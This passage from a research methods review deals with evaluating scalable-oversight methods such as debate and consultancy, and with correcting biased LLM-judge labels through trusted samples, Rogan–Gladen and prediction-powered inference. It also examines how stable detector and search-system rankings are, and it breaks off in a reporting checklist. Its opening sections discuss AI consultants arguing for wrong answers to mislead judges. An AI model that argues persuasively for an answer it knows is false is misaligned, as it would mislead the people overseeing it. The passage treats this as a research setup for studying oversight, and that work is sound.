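Debate ranked first with both kinds of judge, but its lead over consultancy was smaller with human judges (10 points) than with LLM judges (22 points). Humans made better use of a consultant they could not trust, with consultancy raising their accuracy by 18 points over having no help, compared with six points for LLM judges. Humans still did badly when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, most often because they failed to get the consultant to provide the quotations that would have shown the answer was wrong.

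The human result comes from 953 judgments. Debate's lead was clear when people only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001), but less certain when they could ask questions during the exchange (p = 0.048). Khan and colleagues selected the 21 judges from 30 recruits for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. Less careful judges might benefit less from either method.

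The size of the lead also depends on the models that argue. More persuasive debaters made LLM judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier human studies, which had mixed results. Two studies from 2022 found that short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A 2023 study found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did.

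Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and debate beat consultancy on all of them. However, they used only LLM judges, so these results do not establish that debate's lead with human judges extends beyond reading comprehension. They also consider consultancy a weak competitor, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with a judge who answers alone is a stronger test. Debate beat that judge when the debaters had a text the judge could not see, but it had little or no advantage on the other tasks.

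The comparison also changes when the AI chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were equally likely to believe a consultant whether it was right or wrong. Judges in debate were slightly less likely than those in consultancy to accept the AI's choice when it was right, and much less likely when it was wrong. Which method looks better could therefore depend on how often the AI is right.

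Suppose judges accept a consultant's answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. In debate, they accept the AI's answer 75% of the time when it is right and 45% when it is wrong. If the AI is right on 95% of the questions, judges are 77% accurate with consultancy and 74% with debate. If it is right on only 60%, they are 56% accurate with consultancy and 67% with debate. The more accurate method changes even though the judges behave the same way and every label is correct.

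## Checking and correcting a comparison with a trusted sample

Researchers can test a ranking by comparing cheap labels with trusted labels on a sample from each method or condition. They can then check whether the reported difference holds under the trusted labels, or use the errors they find in the cheap labels to correct it.

### Drawing the sample

The trusted sample has to include responses from every method or condition in the comparison, because the label source's bias can differ between them. In one of Crayton's tests, a scorer was meant to detect models accepting a user's claims over several turns of conversation. It detected 69% of the acceptances under one prompt but only 36% under a neutral prompt.

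When an experiment alters the model itself, researchers can easily forget to check the labeler on the altered model's output. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) switched off parts of language models and measured how often their answers were unfair. It scored ten such conditions for a Llama model with a labeler that had not been checked on output from an altered Llama. The researchers later labeled a blind sample of 120 responses by hand, and the labeler matched them on 104.

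Adding a model to the comparison also requires trusted labels for its responses. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) checked its judge on 105 responses covering five models and every prompt condition and subject area, then collected more when Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 5. Adding a judge takes less work, since researchers can run it on responses that already have trusted labels, but they should not assume that it has the old judge's biases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), which covers 15 judges, reports that cheap judges strongly preferred longer answers, while frontier judges showed no such preference.

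Even a sample that covers every condition may contain too few bad responses to test whether the judge catches them. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, the judge and the researchers agreed on whether a description was faithful for 102 of 105 responses, but the judge had labeled all 105 faithful, including the three that were inaccurate.

Adding difficult cases to the trusted sample finds more errors, but the sample's error rates then no longer describe the full set. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.669 on 550 responses that included many difficult ones, compared with 0.916 on a balanced sample. Under one prompt, 67% of the scorer's flags were correct in the sample with many difficult responses, compared with 96% in the balanced one.

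*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends choosing items at random, labeling the same items in every condition, and collecting at least 30 labels per condition. Those items should not be used to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then make fewer errors on them than on the other items.

### Testing a contrast on matched cases

In Crayton's study of questions about invented films, cities and scientists, the balanced sample was too small to show that the scorer's false positive rates differed between prompts. Crayton therefore tested three contrasts directly on matched cases.

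Each of the 300 cases was one model's answer to one question, with 50 cases per model. In each case, the conversation continued from the same earlier reply four separate times, once with each of four prompts. The Neutral prompt asked the model to reconsider. The Certainty-only prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The Confidence prompt also stated that the invented thing existed and asked for an answer without hedging. The Existence×Directness prompt told the model to assume that the thing existed and to answer directly.

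Two LLM raters, Mistral Large 3 (the main rater) and MiniMax M3, labeled all 1,200 responses without seeing the scorer's labels. The table shows the percentage-point differences in how often the models made unsupported claims.

| Contrast | Scorer | Main rater (95% interval) | Second rater | Changed labels that would erase it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only minus Neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 | 7 of 600 |
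| Confidence minus Neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 | 21 of 600 |
| Confidence minus Existence×Directness | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 | 50 of 600 |

The first contrast shrank from 9.3 points with the scorer's labels to 2.3 with the main rater's, and the interval for the smaller estimate includes zero. The 7.0-point difference has an interval of 1.3 to 12.8, so there is better evidence that the scorer overstated the effect than that the effect exists. The other two contrasts kept their direction under both raters, and none of the three reversed.

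The last column shows how fragile each result is. Each prompt has 300 labels, so changing one label moves a contrast by a third of a point, and seven changes that all shrink a 2.3-point contrast would reduce it to zero. The two raters disagreed on 4.75% of all labels. At that rate they would disagree on about 28 of 600, enough to erase the first two contrasts if every disagreement shifted the result in the same direction. Many of the disagreements canceled out, and the raters' estimates differed by at most 3.7 points.

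Neither rater is human, so the audit does not establish the true values. Better labels also cannot fix a comparison between prompts that ask for different things. Existence×Directness invites the model to play along with a made-up premise, so the third contrast does not isolate the effect of pressure.

Matched labeling can require fewer responses than a precise comparison of error rates. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false positive rates would take about 292 responses without unsupported claims per condition. Only 57% of responses in the balanced sample had no unsupported claims, so researchers would need to label about 510 responses per condition, compared with 300 in the matched audit.

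### Correcting a rate with known error rates

Labeling every matched case is often too expensive. Researchers can instead estimate the label source's error rates on a sample and use them to correct the measured rate for all the responses. The standard formula comes from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses sensitivity, which is the true positive rate, and specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate:

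corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false positives that the label source would produce if every response were negative. The denominator then rescales the result.

Crayton applied the formula to the comparison between Confidence and Neutral, using error rates from the balanced sample. Sensitivity was 1.000 under both prompts, and specificity was 0.960 for Neutral and 0.821 for Confidence.

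Neutral: (0.397 + 0.960 − 1) / (1.000 + 0.960 − 1) = 0.357 / 0.960 = 0.372

Confidence: (0.510 + 0.821 − 1) / (1.000 + 0.821 − 1) = 0.331 / 0.821 = 0.403

The correction reduces the contrast from 11.3 points to 3.2 (calculated before rounding). According to the main rater, the contrast was 7.0 points, so the scorer's figure was 4.3 points too high and the corrected figure was 3.8 points too low.

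The interval around the corrected contrast runs from −14.6 to +19.7 points, which is too wide to show even the direction of the effect. The main problem is the small sample. The specificity for Confidence was estimated from 28 responses, five of which were false positives, so the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from 7.9% to 35.6%. Putting the ends of that interval into the correction formula gives corrected rates of 46.8% and 23.9%. This 23-point range in one condition is more than three times the contrast being estimated.

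The corrected rate is also less precise when the denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is small. If *J* is 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes five points in the corrected rate.

More labels would narrow the interval, but the formula also assumes that the error rates in the sample apply to the full set. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows how much this assumption can matter. The paper used two automatic judges to look for wrong labels in part of an image benchmark. The corrected share of wrong labels ranged from 42% to 87% when the error rates came from four other image sets, and was 48% when they were measured against human labels.

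### Why shared error rates cannot repair a ranking

To save labels, researchers may estimate one sensitivity and one specificity and apply them to every method. The corrected difference between two methods is then the measured difference divided by *J*. Because *J* is positive, the correction keeps the original ranking. If the judge's labels produced the wrong ranking, the correction makes the worse method's lead look larger.

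In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, it appeared 12.7 points less accurate. After a shared correction, it appeared 33.0 points less accurate, with an interval of −49.3 to −19.4.

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma (*J* = 0.09) than Qwen (*J* = 0.38). The shared error rates evidently came from Qwen's answers, since −12.7 divided by Qwen's *J* is −33. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer and brought the difference to −0.2 points. But the judge was so poor that the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8, which is too wide to be useful.

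Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and an interval for the difference between them. An interval far from zero rules out using a shared correction, but an interval that includes zero does not make one safe. On mathematics questions, where the interval included zero and the two models were nearly tied, the shared correction still turned a true lead of 0.3 points for Gemma into a deficit of 8.9 points.

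### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels a large set of responses from each method. People label a small random sample, and the judge labels the same sample. The average difference between people and the judge on the sample then becomes the correction for the large set:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set + (people's rate − judge's rate on the sample)

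In the following hypothetical example, the judge labels 5,000 responses from each of two defenses, and people label another 100 from each. Each rate is the share of responses that comply with a harmful request.

| | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, 5,000 responses | 29% | 24% |
| Judge, sample of 100 | 31% | 25% |
| People, same 100 | 21% | 27% |
| Correction | −10 points | +2 points |
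| Corrected rate | 19% | 26% |

Defense B looks 5 points safer under the judge's labels, but defense A looks 7 points safer after the correction. This reversal depends on the correction, which is itself uncertain. Suppose the judge made 12 false positives and missed two cases in A's sample, and made three false positives and missed five cases in B's. If the two samples are independent, the 95% interval for A's rate minus B's runs from −16 to +2 points, so either defense could be safer. With 400 trusted labels per defense and the same proportions, the interval would run from −12 to −2, and A would be safer.

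The judge's labels still help. Using only the 200 human labels, the margin of error would be 11.8 points instead of 9.1. A poor judge, however, would add more noise than information. A refined version called PPI++ therefore gives the judge's contribution a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1:

corrected rate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1, this is the first formula, and with λ = 0, it doesn't use the judge's labels. The best value of λ depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human ones.

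Researchers can correct a comparison without knowing what causes the judge's errors. Arawjo demonstrates this with simulated data on two versions of a writing assistant. The version that produced shorter text was better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge favored length and scored that version 0.08 points lower than the other. The judge had looked reliable, with an agreement score of 0.83 out of 1. With 15 trusted labels per version, the correction put the version with shorter text 1.43 points ahead, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

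The correction is therefore still needed when agreement is high. In another of Arawjo's simulations, two equally good conditions were compared using a judge with a κ of 0.81, and the difference was statistically significant about 37% of the time instead of the expected 5%. Perfect agreement on a small sample can also mislead, because the method then treats the judge as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary cases per condition, with the judge wrong once in each direction, and disclosing them.

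Prediction-powered inference assumes that the trusted sample is a random draw from the responses being compared. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show what happens when the sample has a different share of positive cases. If half of the responses are truly positive, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 labels 60% of them positive, which is 10 points too high. In a trusted sample where only a quarter are positive, the same judge's estimate is 20 points too high. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 20 points from 60% and get 40%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 50%.

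The Rogan–Gladen correction can use an older sample with a different mix of cases, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If they depend on length or style, they can change when those features do. Prediction-powered inference allows errors that depend on length or style, but it needs a fresh random sample from each method. This method would have added nothing to Crayton's matched audit, because the main rater had already labeled every case.

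It also gave the best results in Fiedler's biology comparison, but they were still poor. With Mistral Large as the judge, the refined version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead of 4.8. The interval, from 5.9 to 23.7 points, did not include the true lead.

### How many labels a judge can save

A judge's labels are worth a certain number of extra trusted labels. If researchers have *n* trusted labels among *N* responses, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the trusted ones, then

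effective number of trusted labels = *n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

With 100 trusted labels among 1,000 responses and a ρ² of 0.4, the effective number of trusted labels is 156. Having the judge label more responses, without adding trusted labels, can raise this to at most 167.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's labels are correct at least half the time but no more often than the graded model's answers are. In that case, even the best unbiased correction can at most double the effective number of trusted labels.

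This is because the judge then makes mistakes at least as often as the model does. Suppose a model responds safely to 90 of 100 requests, and the judge mislabels five safe responses as unsafe and five unsafe responses as safe. Only five of the ten responses it flags are unsafe. Although the judge is 90% accurate, ρ² is 0.20, and 100 trusted labels combined with the judge's labels would be at most as informative as 125 trusted labels alone.

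Weak judges are also the ones whose labels most need correcting. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can completely reverse the order of yes-or-no classifiers, such as detectors, that are more accurate than it is. For example, suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 cases. Detector A is right on those 80 and five others, and detector B is right on those 80 and 15 others. B is truly better, with 95 correct to A's 85. But scoring against the judge's labels marks a detector wrong on each case that it gets right and the judge gets wrong, so A scores 95 and B scores 85.

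Dorner and colleagues then measured the possible savings on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the factor was below two, often far below, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing chatbot answers, it was below two for every model. The tested models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on them.

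The limit is looser when grading is much easier than the task itself. In an extended version of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by up to a factor of four. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels also helped on MMLU, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The theorem also covers cheap human labels. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they grade, their labels can at most double the value of expert ones.

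### When to label more cases directly

A researcher with a fixed number of trusted labels can use them to correct a judge or estimate the rates from them alone. Lee and colleagues compare the precision of these two options when the correction is Rogan–Gladen and the judge can label an unlimited number of responses. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the judge to improve precision. At 0.90, the judge improves precision only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%, so labeling responses directly would be more precise for a defense that holds attack success to 5%.

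Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none met their condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between answers. Whether a judge saves labels therefore depends on the task as well as the judge.

In theory, prediction-powered inference with the best weight is never less precise than using the trusted labels alone, but researchers have to estimate that weight, which is hard with few labels. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and discarding the judge's labels if ρ² is below about 0.2. In simulations with a ρ² of 0.2, the gain was as small as 6%.

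A correction can also damage a ranking that was already right. Lee and colleagues ranked six language models by how often Chatbot Arena visitors preferred them, then tried to recover that order from a judge's labels. They repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data, each time reserving some of the human votes for the Rogan–Gladen correction. The table shows how often the whole ranking was correct.

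| Judge | Votes used for correction | Raw labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

For the first two judges, the correction removed more bias than it added noise. GPT-4.1's raw labels usually gave the right ranking, and a correction based on few votes made it less reliable. With four times as many votes, the correction helped. (The raw ranking did worse in that test, probably because fewer comparisons remained for measuring it.)

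The smaller the difference between two oversight methods, the larger the number of direct labels needed to detect it. Crayton's matched audit of 300 pairs found a 2.3-point difference, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so distinguishing a true 2.3-point difference from zero would take roughly 1,700 pairs, even if the labels contained no errors.

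## Reporting how far a ranking depends on its labels

A trusted sample is often too small to settle every comparison in a ranking. Researchers can still report which comparisons have the same winner under every label source they used, and by what margin it wins. The six hallucination detectors in *The Illusion of Progress* are a good example.

### Six detectors under two label sources

The table ranks the detectors by their average AUROC (in parentheses) over the three question sets, using the prompt without example questions. The AUROCs come from the paper, but the ranks and all further calculations from these scores are new.

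| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3 (0.751) | 1 (0.760) | 2 (0.782) | 1 (0.712) |
| EigenScore | 2† (0.763) | 3 (0.686) | 1 (0.817) | 2 (0.656) |
| eRank | 1† (0.765) | 4 (0.638) | 3 (0.765) | 4 (0.611) |
| Perplexity | 4 (0.715) | 2 (0.725) | 4 (0.737) | 5 (0.570) |
| Length-normalized entropy | 5† (0.547) | 5 (0.617) | 5† (0.679) | 3 (0.633) |
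| LogDet | 6† (0.545) | 6 (0.520) | 6† (0.678) | 6 (0.544) |

A dagger marks a near-tie, meaning that the detector next to it in the ranking is less than 0.01 away.

Six detectors form 15 pairs. For Llama, ROUGE-L and the judge rank five of these pairs in opposite orders, so Kendall's τ is (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. For Mistral, they rank three pairs in opposite orders, so τ is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60.

These values depend heavily on which detectors are in the test. LogDet comes last in every column, so it adds five pairs on which the label sources agree. Without it, τ falls to 0 for Llama and 0.40 for Mistral. Adding one weak detector can therefore make a ranking look less sensitive to its labels.

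### The pairs that keep their order

Eight of the 15 pairs have the same order in all four columns. The next table lists these stable pairs and each pair's smallest lead in any column. Its last column shows how many of the 12 separate tests behind the averages (two models, three question sets and two label sources) have the same order.

| Higher AUROC | Lower AUROC | Smallest lead | Same order in separate tests |
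|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Length-normalized entropy | 0.079 | 12 of 12 |
| Semantic entropy | Perplexity | 0.035 | 10 of 12 |
| EigenScore | Length-normalized entropy | 0.023 | 11 of 12 |
| EigenScore | LogDet | 0.112 | 11 of 12 |
| Semantic entropy | LogDet | 0.104 | 11 of 12 |
| eRank | LogDet | 0.067 | 10 of 12 |
| Perplexity | LogDet | 0.026 | 9 of 12 |
| Length-normalized entropy | LogDet | 0.001 | 9 of 12 |

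The list is more useful than τ because it shows which decisions the labels could change. A developer deciding whether to replace perplexity with semantic entropy gets the same answer from both label sources, even though τ is only 0.33 for Llama. But the choice between semantic entropy and EigenScore depends on the labels. For both language models, EigenScore ranks first under ROUGE-L and semantic entropy ranks first under the judge, a change that Mistral's higher τ doesn't show.

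Five of the eight pairs show only that LogDet is the weakest detector, and it trails length-normalized entropy by a negligible margin under ROUGE-L. The list also applies only to this prompt. Adding five example questions reverses each of the three stable pairs without LogDet in at least one of the four columns, and perplexity beats semantic entropy in three of the four columns.

### Resampling the questions

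A small lead may also depend on which questions happened to be in the test. Researchers can estimate this with a bootstrap, which needs the scores and labels for every answer:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take all the detectors' scores and all the label sources' labels.
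3. Recompute every AUROC and rank.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and count how often each pair changes order and how often each detector comes first.

All the detectors should be compared on the same draw, because part of the random error then cancels out. Suppose two AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.010, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is √(0.010² + 0.010² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.010²) = 0.006. With separate draws it would be 0.014, and a real lead of 0.015 would be hard to distinguish from noise.

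The label sources should also share the same draw of questions, so that researchers can see whether a reversal is more than chance. With nearly 4,000 questions per set, the standard error of each average in the example is roughly 0.005. For Llama, eRank's lead of 0.002 over EigenScore under ROUGE-L could easily change sign with a different draw, so it is better to call them tied. Semantic entropy's lead of 0.074 over EigenScore under the judge could not plausibly come from the choice of questions.

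The bootstrap resamples the existing answers and labels without changing them. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a single run, and new answers from the same models might give somewhat different results. Resampling also cannot reveal a consistent bias in the labels, and neither can a larger test set.

### First places that depend on a few votes

Researchers can also look for the smallest set of labels whose removal would change a result. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, did this for language model leaderboards. In historical data from Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 human votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

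GPT-4-1106-preview had lost both of those votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a vote pulls a model's score by the difference between the result and the model's predicted chance of winning. A loss to an opponent that the model should beat 95% of the time therefore pulls its score down by 0.95 units, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent.

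Because testing every possible set of votes would take too long, Huang and colleagues estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. The reversals they report are therefore certain, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes that would also reverse the ranking.

| Leaderboard | Who voted | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
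|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Neither people nor LLM judges gave consistently more robust rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking was more robust because the benchmark uses expert raters and carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, which may be further apart in performance.

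This is a worst-case test, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result means that the top two models were practically tied, which a list of ranks doesn't show, but the leaderboard could still be generally reliable. Crayton's count of how many changed labels would erase a contrast serves the same purpose for safety comparisons, and researchers could report this count for each stable pair.

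### Why agreement between label sources is not proof

Two label sources can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. A biased source can also produce consistent rankings across models. With ROUGE-L labels, the rankings of the six detectors for Llama and Mistral agree on 13 of the 15 pairs of detectors. With the judge's labels, they agree on only 11, although the judge matched human labels far better. ROUGE-L penalizes long answers from both models, and this shared bias makes the two rankings similar.

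Nearly identical label sources add little evidence. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that several variants of ROUGE ranked detectors exactly as ROUGE-1 did, because the reference answers were short. Counting each variant separately can change which method ranks first. In the example, semantic entropy has an average rank of 1.75 over the four columns, ahead of EigenScore at 2.00. Adding a second word-overlap metric with the same ranks as ROUGE-L would change the averages to 2.00 for semantic entropy and 1.83 for EigenScore, which would put EigenScore first.

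LLM judges can share mistakes too. Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested label sources on COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with fixed constraints that a program can check. Most judges' labels produced detector rankings that did not match the ranking from the program's labels. The judges compared each text with a reference, but a text can satisfy every constraint and still mean something completely different from the reference. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced rankings that correlated with the correct one.

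Repeatable verdicts from a judge are only weak evidence that its labels are accurate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on choosing the better of two responses. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave highly repeatable verdicts but strongly favored one position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, but Qwen chose its favored position about 69% of the time.

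A judge's good result on one benchmark is also weak evidence that it will do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which uses objectively correct answers instead of preferences.

If a trusted sample shows that one label source is poorer than another, the poorer source should get less weight. ROUGE-L is the poorer source here, so the reversal between semantic entropy and EigenScore is weak evidence against semantic entropy. Under the judge alone, the order of 11 pairs holds for both language models, and semantic entropy ranks first for both. Researchers should decide which source takes priority before they see the rankings, since they could otherwise discard whichever one makes their own method look worse. They can still report the weaker source's results for comparison with older papers.

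### Averaging over several judges

When several judges are about equally good, Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing each detector's AUROC separately under each judge's labels and averaging the results. They call this SP-MoJI, for "selective prediction using mixture of judges and instructions":

SP-MoJI = (AUROC under judge 1 + … + AUROC under judge *K*) / *K*

This is different from combining the judges' labels first and computing one AUROC, as three answers are enough to show.

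| Answer | Detector score | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Y | 0.5 | good | bad | good | good |
| Z | 0.1 | good | good | bad | good |

The detector's AUROC is 1 under each of the first two judges' labels. Judge 3 labels X and Z bad, but the detector ranks X above Y and Z below Y, so its AUROC under judge 3's labels is 0.5. The three AUROCs average 0.83, but the AUROC under the majority labels is 1 because the other two judges outvote judge 3 on Z.

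The choice between averaging results across judges and scoring against their majority vote depends on the judges' errors. Suppose each of three judges flips 20% of balanced labels at random. Detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would then score an expected 0.68 and 0.62 under each judge. Averaging across judges makes these estimates steadier but leaves their expected values unchanged. If the errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time, and the detectors score 0.74 and 0.66, which restores part of the gap between them.

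SP-MoJI keeps each judge's results separate, so researchers can report, for example, that a detector ranked first under nine of ten judges. A single AUROC computed from majority labels would not show this.

Using four judges halved the standard deviation, as expected for independent draws, because the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of judges. But Ielanskyi and colleagues drew the judges at random from a fixed pool, so their calculation cannot reveal a bias shared by the whole pool. It also measures the spread in one detector's score, whereas a ranking depends on differences between detectors. A strict judge that lowers every detector's AUROC by the same amount adds to that spread without changing the ranking.

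### One rating for many tests

To summarize results across many tasks and models, the same paper uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each test is a game between two detectors, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. The expected chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R* is a detector's rating. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. Unlike an average rank, the rating can also compare detectors that were not all tested on the same tasks.

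Ielanskyi and colleagues rated detectors separately for each kind of task, which showed that no detector was best at everything. EigenScore and the simple G-NLL did well on code, for instance, and adjusting for length lowered performance on nearly every kind of task.

However, a rating that pools label sources can hide a reversal. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy beats EigenScore in one of six tests with ROUGE-L labels and in all six with the judge's labels. The winner depends almost entirely on the labels, yet pooling the tests gives semantic entropy seven wins in 12, which for these two detectors alone corresponds to a lead of only about 58 Elo points. Elo also ignores the size of a win, so an AUROC lead of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.2. Researchers should therefore compute separate ratings for each label source and report the AUROCs with them.

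### Search engines and human disagreement

Rankings can also remain stable despite much disagreement about labels, and the best-known evidence comes from tests of search engines. Researchers compare search engines on a fixed set of documents and search topics, using human labels for which documents are relevant. Since the 1990s, many of these comparisons have taken place at TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

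People often disagree about which documents are relevant. To test whether this affects how systems rank, NIST collected three independent sets of labels for 48 TREC-4 topics. It used 14 assessors in all, with one main assessor and two others for each topic. Ellen Voorhees then ranked the competing systems under different combinations of the labels. The mean τ between the rankings was 0.938, according to *Consistency*, a NIST slide on the experiment. Voorhees (2000) concluded in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* that comparisons of systems are stable despite substantial differences in the labels.

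This is plausible because labels are attached to documents, so if an assessor wrongly rejects a document, every system that found it loses credit. Disagreements that favor no system also tend to cancel out over many topics, as in Frick and colleagues' comparison of language models. Bias is more harmful than missing data because it does not cancel out. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, recommends a small, fair set of labels over a larger one that may be biased.

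In another NIST experiment, three judges labeled the answers to 198 questions. Choosing one judge for each question gives 3¹⁹⁸ possible sets of labels. NIST's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)* describes ranking the systems with each of 100,003 sampled sets. This bootstrap over labels instead of questions suits equally qualified raters, but it would not suit a mixture of ROUGE-L and human labels, because ROUGE-L's errors can't be treated as reasonable differences of opinion.

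*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe et al., 2025) repeated Voorhees's study with modern search systems. Eight researchers relabeled documents for 43 topics, with two people per topic. They used four grades and had no description of what the searcher wanted. Their agreement with the original labels was very low (κ between 0.11 and 0.19), but τ between the system rankings was still 0.897, or 0.879 using only the new labels.

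Parry and colleagues also computed a swap probability for each pair of systems. They drew 10,000 mixed sets of labels, counted how often each system ranked higher, and divided the smaller count by the total. The result is 0 if the order never changes and 0.5 if each system ranks higher half the time. Systems that used LLMs, or had learned from their output, changed position the most. A system that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly in the ranking.

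### The dispute over LLM relevance labels

Researchers disagree about whether LLMs can replace human assessors. UMBRELA, a tool that asks an LLM to grade relevance, ranked 75 systems at TREC 2024 much as human assessors did (τ = 0.89), and its developers concluded that it could replace human labels. Clarke and Dietz (2024) reject that conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They point out that *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already found a τ of 0.86 with an older model and still warned against abandoning human assessors.

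Their main statistical objection is that weak systems inflate τ, as LogDet does among the six detectors. Among the 20 best systems, τ was only 0.51, so UMBRELA and the human assessors ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. Researchers rely on comparisons among these top systems to show that a new system beats the best existing ones. However, people had judged only 27 queries, and human assessors might also disagree with each other more about 20 close competitors than about all 75 systems, so the 0.51 does not show how much of the disagreement comes from using an LLM.

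Clarke and Dietz's evidence on circularity is stronger. One team deliberately built a search system from LLM relevance judgments, and it ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under human ones. Clarke and Dietz also simulated every system using UMBRELA's grades to reorder its results. The reordering improved the results by human standards, but UMBRELA's ranking of the systems then agreed much less with the human ranking. Among the top 60 systems, τ fell to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40.

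τ can also be high when the error for one system is large. Voorhees, in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, reports a test of LLM labels on 129 entries from an older TREC competition. The τ was 0.880, but one entry fell by 74 places. The biggest changes in rank were among the "manual" entries, for which people had helped with the searches.

Studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether a ranking stays the same when the labels change. *NormasTCU* (2026), which tested search in Brazilian legal documents, follows Voorhees's convention that rankings are practically equivalent when τ is at least 0.9 and noticeably different when it is below 0.8. When systems were ranked by the share of relevant documents in their first ten results, LLM labels gave τ values from 0.79 to 0.87. One human annotator's labels moved a system from third place to ninth, possibly because that annotator had judged fewer documents.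 *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which LLM labels preserved the ranking on some measures of search quality but not on others.

*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a compromise in which LLMs label high-confidence cases and people label the rest. This saves human effort, but the LLMs' high-confidence mistakes would remain and could still favor systems built on similar models.

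### A reporting checklist

Young recommends reporting a range of results across several classifiers and publishing their full prompts. A report that ranks oversight methods can do this and show how far the order depends on the labels by following six steps:

- **Fix the label sources in advance.** State the definition each one applies and which one takes priority if they disagree. For detectors, also fix whether a high score or a low one counts as suspicious.
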